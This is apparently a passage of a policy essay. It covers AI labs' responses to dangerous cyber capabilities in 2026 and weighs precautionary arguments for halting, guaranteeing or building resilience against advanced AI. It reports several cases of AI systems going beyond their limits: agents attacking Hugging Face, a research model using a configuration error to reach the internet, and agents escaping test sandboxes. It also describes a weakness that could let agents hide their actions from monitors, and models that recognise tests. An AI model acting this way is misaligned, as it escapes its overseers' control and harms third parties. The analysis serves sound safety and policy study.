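| 7 August | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, and pauses work on it that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | It announces that it has paused some training for two weeks, and that its largest planned run is still on hold |
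| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It declares Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It begins a restricted release |

Part of OpenAI's plan worked as an adaptive plan should. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that the company acted before it had proof that Astra had crossed the line. It published its doubts the day after forming them, isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent.

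By 1 September the evidence was strong, because experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and use them to take control of the computer running the browser. OpenAI released the model two days after declaring it Critical. This did not break the framework, which requires enough safeguards at that level but does not require a halt. At first, OpenAI gave the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. It also argues that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

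The word "sufficiently" is the weak point. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. This is a large improvement, but about one attempt in twelve still got past the model's training, and other safeguards have to stop those. OpenAI has not published a limit on how many attempts may get past all the safeguards. It also wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the safeguards and earns money from the release. The Environment Agency also writes its own triggers, but outsiders can check the sea level at Southend for themselves.

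The threshold may also be too high. Only the Critical level requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI had not declared any model Critical when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the framework did not yet require those safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to go beyond the existing framework because the risks of training and testing models internally were growing.

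### The pauses of autumn 2026

On 20 September, less than three weeks after Astra's release began, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research separately described weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups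 that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates this to 28 September and says the company's researchers had raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. On 5 November, OpenAI gave vetted customers a specialised hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical.

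Several of these decisions followed an incident or a warning from staff, and no capability threshold required them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a system that relies less on thresholds. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and prepares safety cases for them. These measures should catch some problems that a list of dangerous abilities would miss, although OpenAI still decides whether a model passes at each stage.

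Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research future ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

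Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but wants laws to slow it down. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that his proposals include blocking the training or release of any model that reaches certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This proposal is close to the rule Anthropic gave up in February, except that it would bind every company and the government would enforce it.

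Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, so the dispute is mainly about more capable ones.

The delays do show that companies will sometimes slow down even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But a company that chooses its own delay can pick one it can tolerate. It is still unknown whether a company would accept a delay that made it lose the lead, and a binding trigger would matter most in that case.

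### What if the response comes too late?

If a response comes late, people need to be able to undo the harm. OpenAI's new monitoring aims to keep that harm small by raising an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Detecting, deciding and acting should therefore take about an hour, instead of the week or more OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

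Responding within an hour is fast enough if an agent needs a day to break into a system, but not if it needs ten minutes. That speed doesn't help if the monitor doesn't recognise the activity as suspicious.

Recovery from cyber attacks also depends on people outside the AI companies. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. It also reports that the model helped write working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. Programmers can repair these flaws, but every organisation using the software must then install the repairs before attackers find the same flaws with a similar model.

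Some of the thresholds concern harms that can hardly be reversed. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights or an engineered virus that has begun to spread. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage covers only irreversible harm, and the company notes that such sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed. Safeguards against these harms have to be ready before a model can cause them, so early warning and a margin for error matter most for these thresholds, where the tests are also least conclusive.

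### Robust Decision Making for AI policy

A few researchers have tried to apply Robust Decision Making, the method of testing policies against many simulated futures, to AI policy. A post on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, proposed this in 2023. In 2025 RAND applied the method to automation policy.

Automation is a promising subject for the method because economists already have models that connect investment in machines with output and wages, and analysts can use these for the simulations. There is no accepted model of how people might lose control of an AI system. Analysts could invent one and run it thousands of times, but the results would depend mostly on their assumptions.

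A very simple model can still clarify an argument, such as Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Let *a* be the risk from the company's own models and *b* the risk from everyone else's. Suppose that a pause removes *a* but raises *b* by a fraction *k*, because the company loses influence and does less safety research. The total risk falls from *a* + *b* to (1 + *k*)*b* if

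*k* < *a* / *b*.

If the company's models account for a fifth of the total risk, *a* / *b* is one quarter, so the total risk falls if it alone pauses, unless the pause makes everyone else's models more than 25 per cent riskier. Like the seaside town's 6 per cent, the 25 per cent is a threshold, not an estimate.

Anthropic's statements suggest different values of *k*. In its policy, the company warns that pausing alone might let the least careful developers set the pace, which would make *k* positive and perhaps large. In his November essay, Amodei argues that other companies tend to copy Anthropic's responsible practices, partly to compete for staff. If they copied its delays too, *k* would be negative, and pausing alone would reduce the risk even if Anthropic's own models added almost nothing to it. Both could be true for pauses of different lengths, since competitors might copy a six-week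 delay but use a two-year delay to take the lead.

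## When should a technology be withheld?

Some people argue that certain technologies should not be built or released until someone shows that they are safe, however large the promised benefits. By contrast, a company that pauses training usually plans to resume it. The best-known argument for withholding such technologies begins with the example of a gambler.

### The argument from ruin

Suppose a casino lets a woman bet everything she owns once a year. She has a 99 per cent chance of doubling her money and a 1 per cent chance of losing it all, after which she can never play again. Each bet multiplies her wealth by 1.98 on average, so if she goes by expected value she will bet every year. But her chance of losing everything within 100 years is

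1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

The average is still enormous, because in the other 37 per cent of cases she has doubled her money 100 times. If thousands of such gamblers pooled their winnings, each one's share would be close to that average. A single gambler will probably end up with nothing, and humanity is in her position because it has no others to pool with.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. By "ruin" they mean a loss that allows no recovery, such as human extinction. A society that accepts a small "one-off" risk of ruin and survives will find the next such risk just as reasonable. If each risk carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the overall chance of ruin reaches 50% after about 7,000 of them.

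The precautionary principle would rule out almost everything if it applied to ordinary dangers, so Taleb and colleagues restrict it to harm that can spread through a whole system and in which one event can outweigh all the others together. A pandemic qualifies, but heart attacks don't, because no single day could account for most of a year's cases. They would weigh the risks and benefits of small amounts of nuclear power in the ordinary way, since an accident stays fairly local. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops because the crops can cross-breed with wild plants and people eat them all over the world.

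Asking whether harm could spread is a useful test under deep uncertainty because analysts can often answer without knowing what the harm would be. A self-sustaining gene drive clearly fails this test. Taleb and colleagues also reject doubts about a scientific model as a reason to relax. If a town has a five-metre levee and its experts expect floods of up to four metres, the town is safe even if they are wrong by half a metre, but it may flood if they are wrong by two metres.

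One gap in the argument is that the figure of 63 per cent assumes the risk stays the same. If people learned from each exposure and halved the risk every year, starting from 1 per cent, the total risk would never exceed 2 per cent.

Taleb and colleagues also treat ruin as infinitely bad, so any chance of it outweighs any benefit. But this makes a one-in-a-million chance of ruin as bad as a one-in-ten chance, because both give an infinite expected loss. A government choosing between two policies that each risk ruin would have no reason to prefer the safer one. The argument works better if ruin is treated as extremely, but not infinitely, bad.

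The claim by Taleb and colleagues about crops is also disputed. Farmers have grown modified crops commercially for about 30 years without a global disaster. Taleb's group replies that surviving several rounds of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. They are right that the record alone is weak evidence. By the arithmetic used for airliner software, 30 years without a disaster show with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 10 per cent. But biologists have other evidence. Maize, for instance, hardly survives unless farmers sow it, so it is unlikely to take over the wild.

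### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. Its versions differ so much that people can support one and reject another.

The governments that signed the Rio Declaration in 1992 agreed to a weak version of the precautionary principle, which says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A group of scientists, officials and campaigners who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) lists four versions that the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished. The last column of the table applies them to an imaginary new pesticide that might harm bees.

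| Version | Rule | For the pesticide |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty does not prevent regulation | The regulator may restrict it before anyone proves harm |
| Margin of safety | Stay well below the level at which harm appears | Farmers may use a tenth of the lowest dose that hurt bees |
| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards unless the risk is negligible | Farmers must use sprayers that keep it off flowers |
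| Prohibitory | Ban it unless its supporters show that the risk is negligible | Nobody may sell it yet |

Hardly anybody objects to the first version, weak precaution. Sunstein calls it a truism, useful mainly against companies that demand certainty before they will accept a rule. People disagree about strong versions, such as the last.

### Does strong precaution rule out every option?

Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. For example, it rules out releasing the gene-drive mosquitoes because they might damage an ecosystem, but it also seems to rule out keeping them in the laboratory, because malaria would go on killing people.

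He thinks people find the principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, they assume that nature is benign, and they focus on dangers that come easily to mind. Those dangers vary by country. When he wrote, Europeans were more cautious than Americans about hormones in beef, while Americans were more cautious about mad cow disease.

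One reply is that the Wingspread rule covers only activities, and leaving nature alone is not an activity. That makes the rule usable, but a child's death from malaria is just as bad when it results from inaction.

The ruin argument is a better reply. Malaria does terrible but bounded harm, whereas the harm from a gene drive that spreads across a continent might be unbounded. A rule that forbids only ruin therefore forbids releasing the drive but allows withholding it. However, the rule would still forbid the release if malaria killed ten times as many people.

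*Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) gives an example of the same difficulty in private life. The economist John Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls's use of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Harsanyi imagines a man in New York who can keep a dull, badly paid job there or take an excellent one in Chicago, which he can reach in time only by plane. The plane might crash, so a man who follows maximin stays in New York. Harsanyi would have him maximise expected utility instead, weighting the crash by its small probability.

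### When is the worst case decisive?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, accepts that maximin is a bad general rule and asks when it is a good one. He takes three conditions from Rawls:

1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that they could hardly accept.

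Gardiner adds that the feared outcome must be realistic, so that nobody has to plan for every imaginable disaster. The flight to Chicago fails the first condition, since airlines have excellent records, and the second, since the man wants the better job very much. The mosquitoes also fail the second, because they could save lives. Gardiner thought climate change might meet all the conditions, if rich countries could cut emissions without giving up much that matters to them.

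The second condition, that the gains matter little, is the most doubtful for advanced AI, because someone who expects AI to cure cancer will disagree.

Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, report that philosophers increasingly support a special principle for catastrophes, even though many doubt that a single precautionary principle covers everything. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, denies that any single decision rule could capture what people mean by precaution, and offers several practices from navigation instead. Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle becomes incoherent as a decision rule once stated precisely, and Rush Stewart (2025) extends this result to deep uncertainty.

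Another approach gives bad outcomes extra weight without letting them decide everything. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, starts from the fact that reasonable people differ in how cautious they are, even when they agree on the odds. She represents a person's caution with a function that converts the probability of doing well into a weight. For a cautious person, the weight might be the square of that probability.

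Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $100 million. The cautious person gives the good outcome a weight of 0.99², or 0.9801, which leaves 0.0199 for the disaster. She would therefore pay up to $199 million to remove the risk.

Buchak argues that a government doesn't know how cautious future people will be, so it should choose for them as the most cautious reasonable person would. That supports costly cuts in emissions even if the risk of disaster is fairly small. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) adds that this kind of caution is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown odds. But Buchak's method needs probabilities, and for AI the rival estimates may differ too much for any reasonable degree of caution to settle what to do.

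### Precaution as a search for evidence

Andy Stirling, whose matrix separates risk from ignorance, thinks that precaution is mainly a way of investigating, and that critics are wrong to treat it as a rule for making the final decision. When a threat is serious and knowledge is poor, officials should look at more kinds of harm, more alternatives and more sources of evidence than an ordinary risk assessment covers. For a pesticide, they would ask whether anyone has tested it on wild bees, who paid for the tests, and whether farmers could protect the crop some other way.

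According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the Wingspread statement also calls for an open and democratic process and a full examination of the alternatives. People who quote the statement often leave this part out.

Such a search might have exposed the dangers of asbestos earlier. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned about the dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999. Her evidence was too thin to justify a ban at the time, but it was enough to justify a proper study of the workers' lungs.

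This largely avoids Sunstein's objection, because a study doesn't rule anything out. But officials still have to decide whether people may use the product during the study. In 1974 a group of biologists chose to hold off on some of their own experiments while the risks were studied.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. The virus could cause tumours in animals, and the bacteria were related to ones that live in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

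In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. They kept a few experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned the agreement into formal guidelines in 1976.

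Several things made the halt workable:

- It was narrow. Biologists could tell whether an experiment was on the list, and could carry on with everything else.
- It had a planned end, since the letter also called for the conference.
- Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public grants, so funders could enforce the rules.
- Delay was cheap. It lasted about seven months, and no company had products nearly ready to sell.
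- There was a safeguard to wait for. Besides sealed laboratories, the scientists could use weakened bacteria that would die outside them.

Later experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than the scientists had feared, and the institutes began to relax the guidelines in 1979. James Watson came to regret signing the letter. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that scientists can pause research and later resume it, but not that the pause prevented a disaster.

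The 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments had a serious limit, since it relied on laboratories that published their work and needed grants, and so had reasons to comply. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret biological weapons programme that had no such reasons and went on to use genetic engineering.

### Halting or slowing advanced AI

Roman Yampolskiy wants nobody to build general superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at almost everything. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he says he sees no good long-term outcome for humanity if somebody does. On another podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), he said he had examined each of the tools people would need for control and found them all impossible. He said experts tend to disagree and ask for more money and time.

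The case for a halt doesn't depend on his doubtful proof that people can't predict a more intelligent system. Supporters need only claim that nobody has a reliable method of control now and that a failure could be final. If a superintelligent system were used for a century, its safeguards would have to hold throughout, and a 1 per cent yearly chance of permanently losing control would accumulate as the gambler's risk did. Supporters can then argue that the companies bear the burden of proof because they chose to create the risk for everybody else.

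A public statement in October 2025 similarly called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories. This is the prohibitory version of precaution. The ban would leave existing products alone, but the condition for lifting it is much vaguer than the Asilomar list. Nobody has defined how much agreement is enough, or how close to superintelligence a company may get before it breaks the rule.

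In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* makes clear that the letter is not a call for a pause, though people sometimes describe it as one. Fortune (2026) reports the signatories' claim that the world does not yet have such tools, and finds the letter's language rather vague. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports the request and would go somewhat further.

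Such tools would keep a later choice open, as the foundations of the seaside town's extendable barrier do. Someone who thinks a halt would be a mistake today could still want governments to be able to order one, though someone who distrusts governments might prefer that they couldn't.

### Guarantees before deployment

Touzet and colleagues arrive at a different demand by comparing AI with five older industries. All five estimate some probabilities, but they also set requirements that a system must meet however unlikely the failure is. For these requirements, which engineers call deterministic, they choose a severe accident, assume bad conditions, and check whether the system survives. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. A reactor must avoid core damage if a coolant pipe breaks and the worst single failure of a safety system happens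 as well.

The US Navy's rules for submarines are the strictest of the five. The navy began its SUBSAFE programme after the *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard in 1963. Builders must show by measurements and tests that the hull will stay watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. The programme does not accept probabilistic estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them. The navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

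Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms from AI are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove that these harms cannot happen. The comparison with airliners supports a weaker rule, that developers must meet some named conditions whatever the estimated odds. An airliner that can climb on one engine may still crash if both fail, so passing the test rules out one named accident but leaves others possible.

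Developers can't meet such a rule with today's most capable models, which weren't designed to make proofs possible. Touzet and colleagues add that no one can directly test for a permanent loss of control, and they call for much more research on verifiably safe AI.

One research programme of this kind comes from Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose three components:

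1. A **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect everything around it.
2. A **safety specification**, which states what effects are acceptable.
3. A **verifier**, which provides a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of excluding it.

Suppose an AI system doses a town's drinking water with chlorine. The world model is a set of equations for how the chlorine mixes and decays, and the specification is that the chlorine level must stay between two limits. The verifier checks that no dose the system can order would push the level outside those limits. People don't have to understand the neural network that picks the doses, which is a great advantage when nobody can list the network's parts.

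However, the guarantee depends on the equations being accurate and complete. If the system could also send messages, the equations would not cover it persuading an engineer to open a valve by hand. For a general assistant that talks to millions of people, the world model would have to describe how those people respond, and nobody knows how to write such a model.

Under a rule that requires guarantees before release, a company could probably deploy the chlorine system fairly soon, but it could not release a general-purpose model at the current frontier until the research succeeds. The rule's advantage over a plain ban is that the halt would end when somebody produced a proof, which is a clearer condition than scientific agreement.

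### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think both positions rest on a mistaken picture of AI. They compare AI with electricity, which brought factory owners little gain until they had redesigned their factories around electric motors, a process that took about 40 years. Likewise, a new AI model may appear suddenly, but hospitals and banks take years to change how they work, and they tend to be slower when the use is riskier. This delay leaves time to find problems.

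They also distinguish capability from power. An AI system can do great damage only if people give it access to something important, and they expect people to do so only after it has proved reliable in less important work. A system that pursues its goals by dangerous means would then fail there first. Ordinary methods, such as audits, limited permissions and circuit breakers, would keep it under control.

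To counter misuse, they would put most of the defences at the attack's target. A model that writes a polite email asking somebody to open an attachment often lacks the information to distinguish a colleague from a criminal. The recipient's email filter is more likely to detect an attack because it can inspect the attachment.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic restrictions would do harm. As advanced AI becomes cheaper to build, governments would have to watch more and more people to stop them building it. A few licensed companies would hold great power, and everyone would depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect everyone. They recommend resilience instead, through better defences, more people who understand the technology, incident reporting and research to reduce the uncertainty. These measures are useful whether or not AI turns out to be an ordinary technology,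 whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think a ban would make things worse if AI is ordinary.

This policy is robust in the sense used for the seaside town, and events partly support it. Hugging Face survived the attack by OpenAI's agents, and companies have since tightened their controls. But the attack also counts against the argument, because the harm began during a developer's own tests and so was not delayed by institutions being slow to adopt the agents. Models that recognise tests are a further problem, since good behaviour when little is at stake is reassuring only if the system behaves the same way when more is at stake.

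### Where do the three positions part?

| Question | Halt or slow | Guarantees first | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people recover from the worst harm? | No | Not from some kinds | Usually |
| Will smaller failures come first? | Perhaps not | Nobody should rely on it | Yes |
| What does delay cost? | Far less than ruin | Less than the worst harms | A great deal |
| Can governments enforce a halt? | Yes, if they cooperate | Yes, by licensing | Only by intrusive means |
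| Can developers give guarantees? | Yampolskiy thinks never | Yes, after more research | Most uses don't need them |

The prospects for recovery are easier to judge one harm at a time. A hospital can restore its records after most cyber attacks, and a company can withdraw a model that flatters its users. But nobody can withdraw an engineered virus once it has been released or, perhaps, a capable AI system that has copied itself to computers around the world. A person could accept resilience for the recoverable harms and demand a halt or a guarantee for the irreversible ones. The remaining dispute would be about how likely the irreversible harms are, and nobody has good evidence on that.

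A rough calculation shows how much depends on the cost of delay. Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and that losing control of it would kill all eight billion people alive. A year's delay is then worth its cost in lives if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than

1 million / 8 billion = 1 in 8,000.

Supporters of a halt will say that a reduction as small as 1 in 8,000 is easy to achieve, and that counting future generations would lower the threshold further. But the effect of a year's delay depends on what developers do with it. The risk may fall by much more than 1 in 8,000 if they find better safeguards, or rise if the delay gives the lead to less careful developers. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that nobody can estimate such small changes in an unprecedented risk, and that acting on such estimates could justify almost any restriction.

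A government can evidently stop a particular company from offering a particular model. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. It is much harder to stop every company in every country from training such a model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view in the industry that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that stopping alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage.

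The biologists of 1974 had an easier task in most respects. They had little money at stake, a short list of experiments and a safeguard they could expect within a year or two. AI companies have large revenues, and nobody can say when a reliable method of control will be ready. But training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, which is harder to hide than a flask of bacteria. That advantage will shrink if developers learn to train dangerous models with much less computing power.

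### What evidence would change people's minds?

Supporters of a halt should worry less if a method of control kept working as models grew more capable, even when teams with full access tried hard to break it and the models couldn't tell they were being tested. Such evidence might satisfy many of the people who signed the 2025 statement. It would not satisfy Yampolskiy, who thinks control is impossible in principle and would have to find an error in his own arguments to change his mind.

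Proofs that extend beyond cases like the chlorine system would be important evidence for those who want guarantees first. A proof about an AI agent that deals with strangers by email would be impressive if the world model behind the proof also predicted the strangers' behaviour well. If ten more years of research produced no such proof, supporters would have to choose between a very long halt and accepting estimates instead of guarantees.

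Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be weaker if AI systems began to cause serious harm faster than people could repair it, or if a system with a long, clean record on minor tasks did something disastrous soon after it got more access. It would be stronger if several more generations of much more capable models produced only failures that people could contain.

Taleb and colleagues point out that evidence of ruin arrives, by definition, too late to use, so someone who will support a halt only after a catastrophe may never get the chance. But anyone who treats every year without incident as luck, or as a sign that AI models are hiding their intentions, has no way to find out that the danger was small.

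Supporters of resilience and supporters of a halt could both reduce the problem by naming in advance the lesser events that would change their positions. A supporter of resilience might agree to back a halt if an AI system escaped its developer and people needed more than a month to shut down every copy. A supporter of a halt might agree to let training resume if independent teams spent two years trying to make a more capable system escape and failed.
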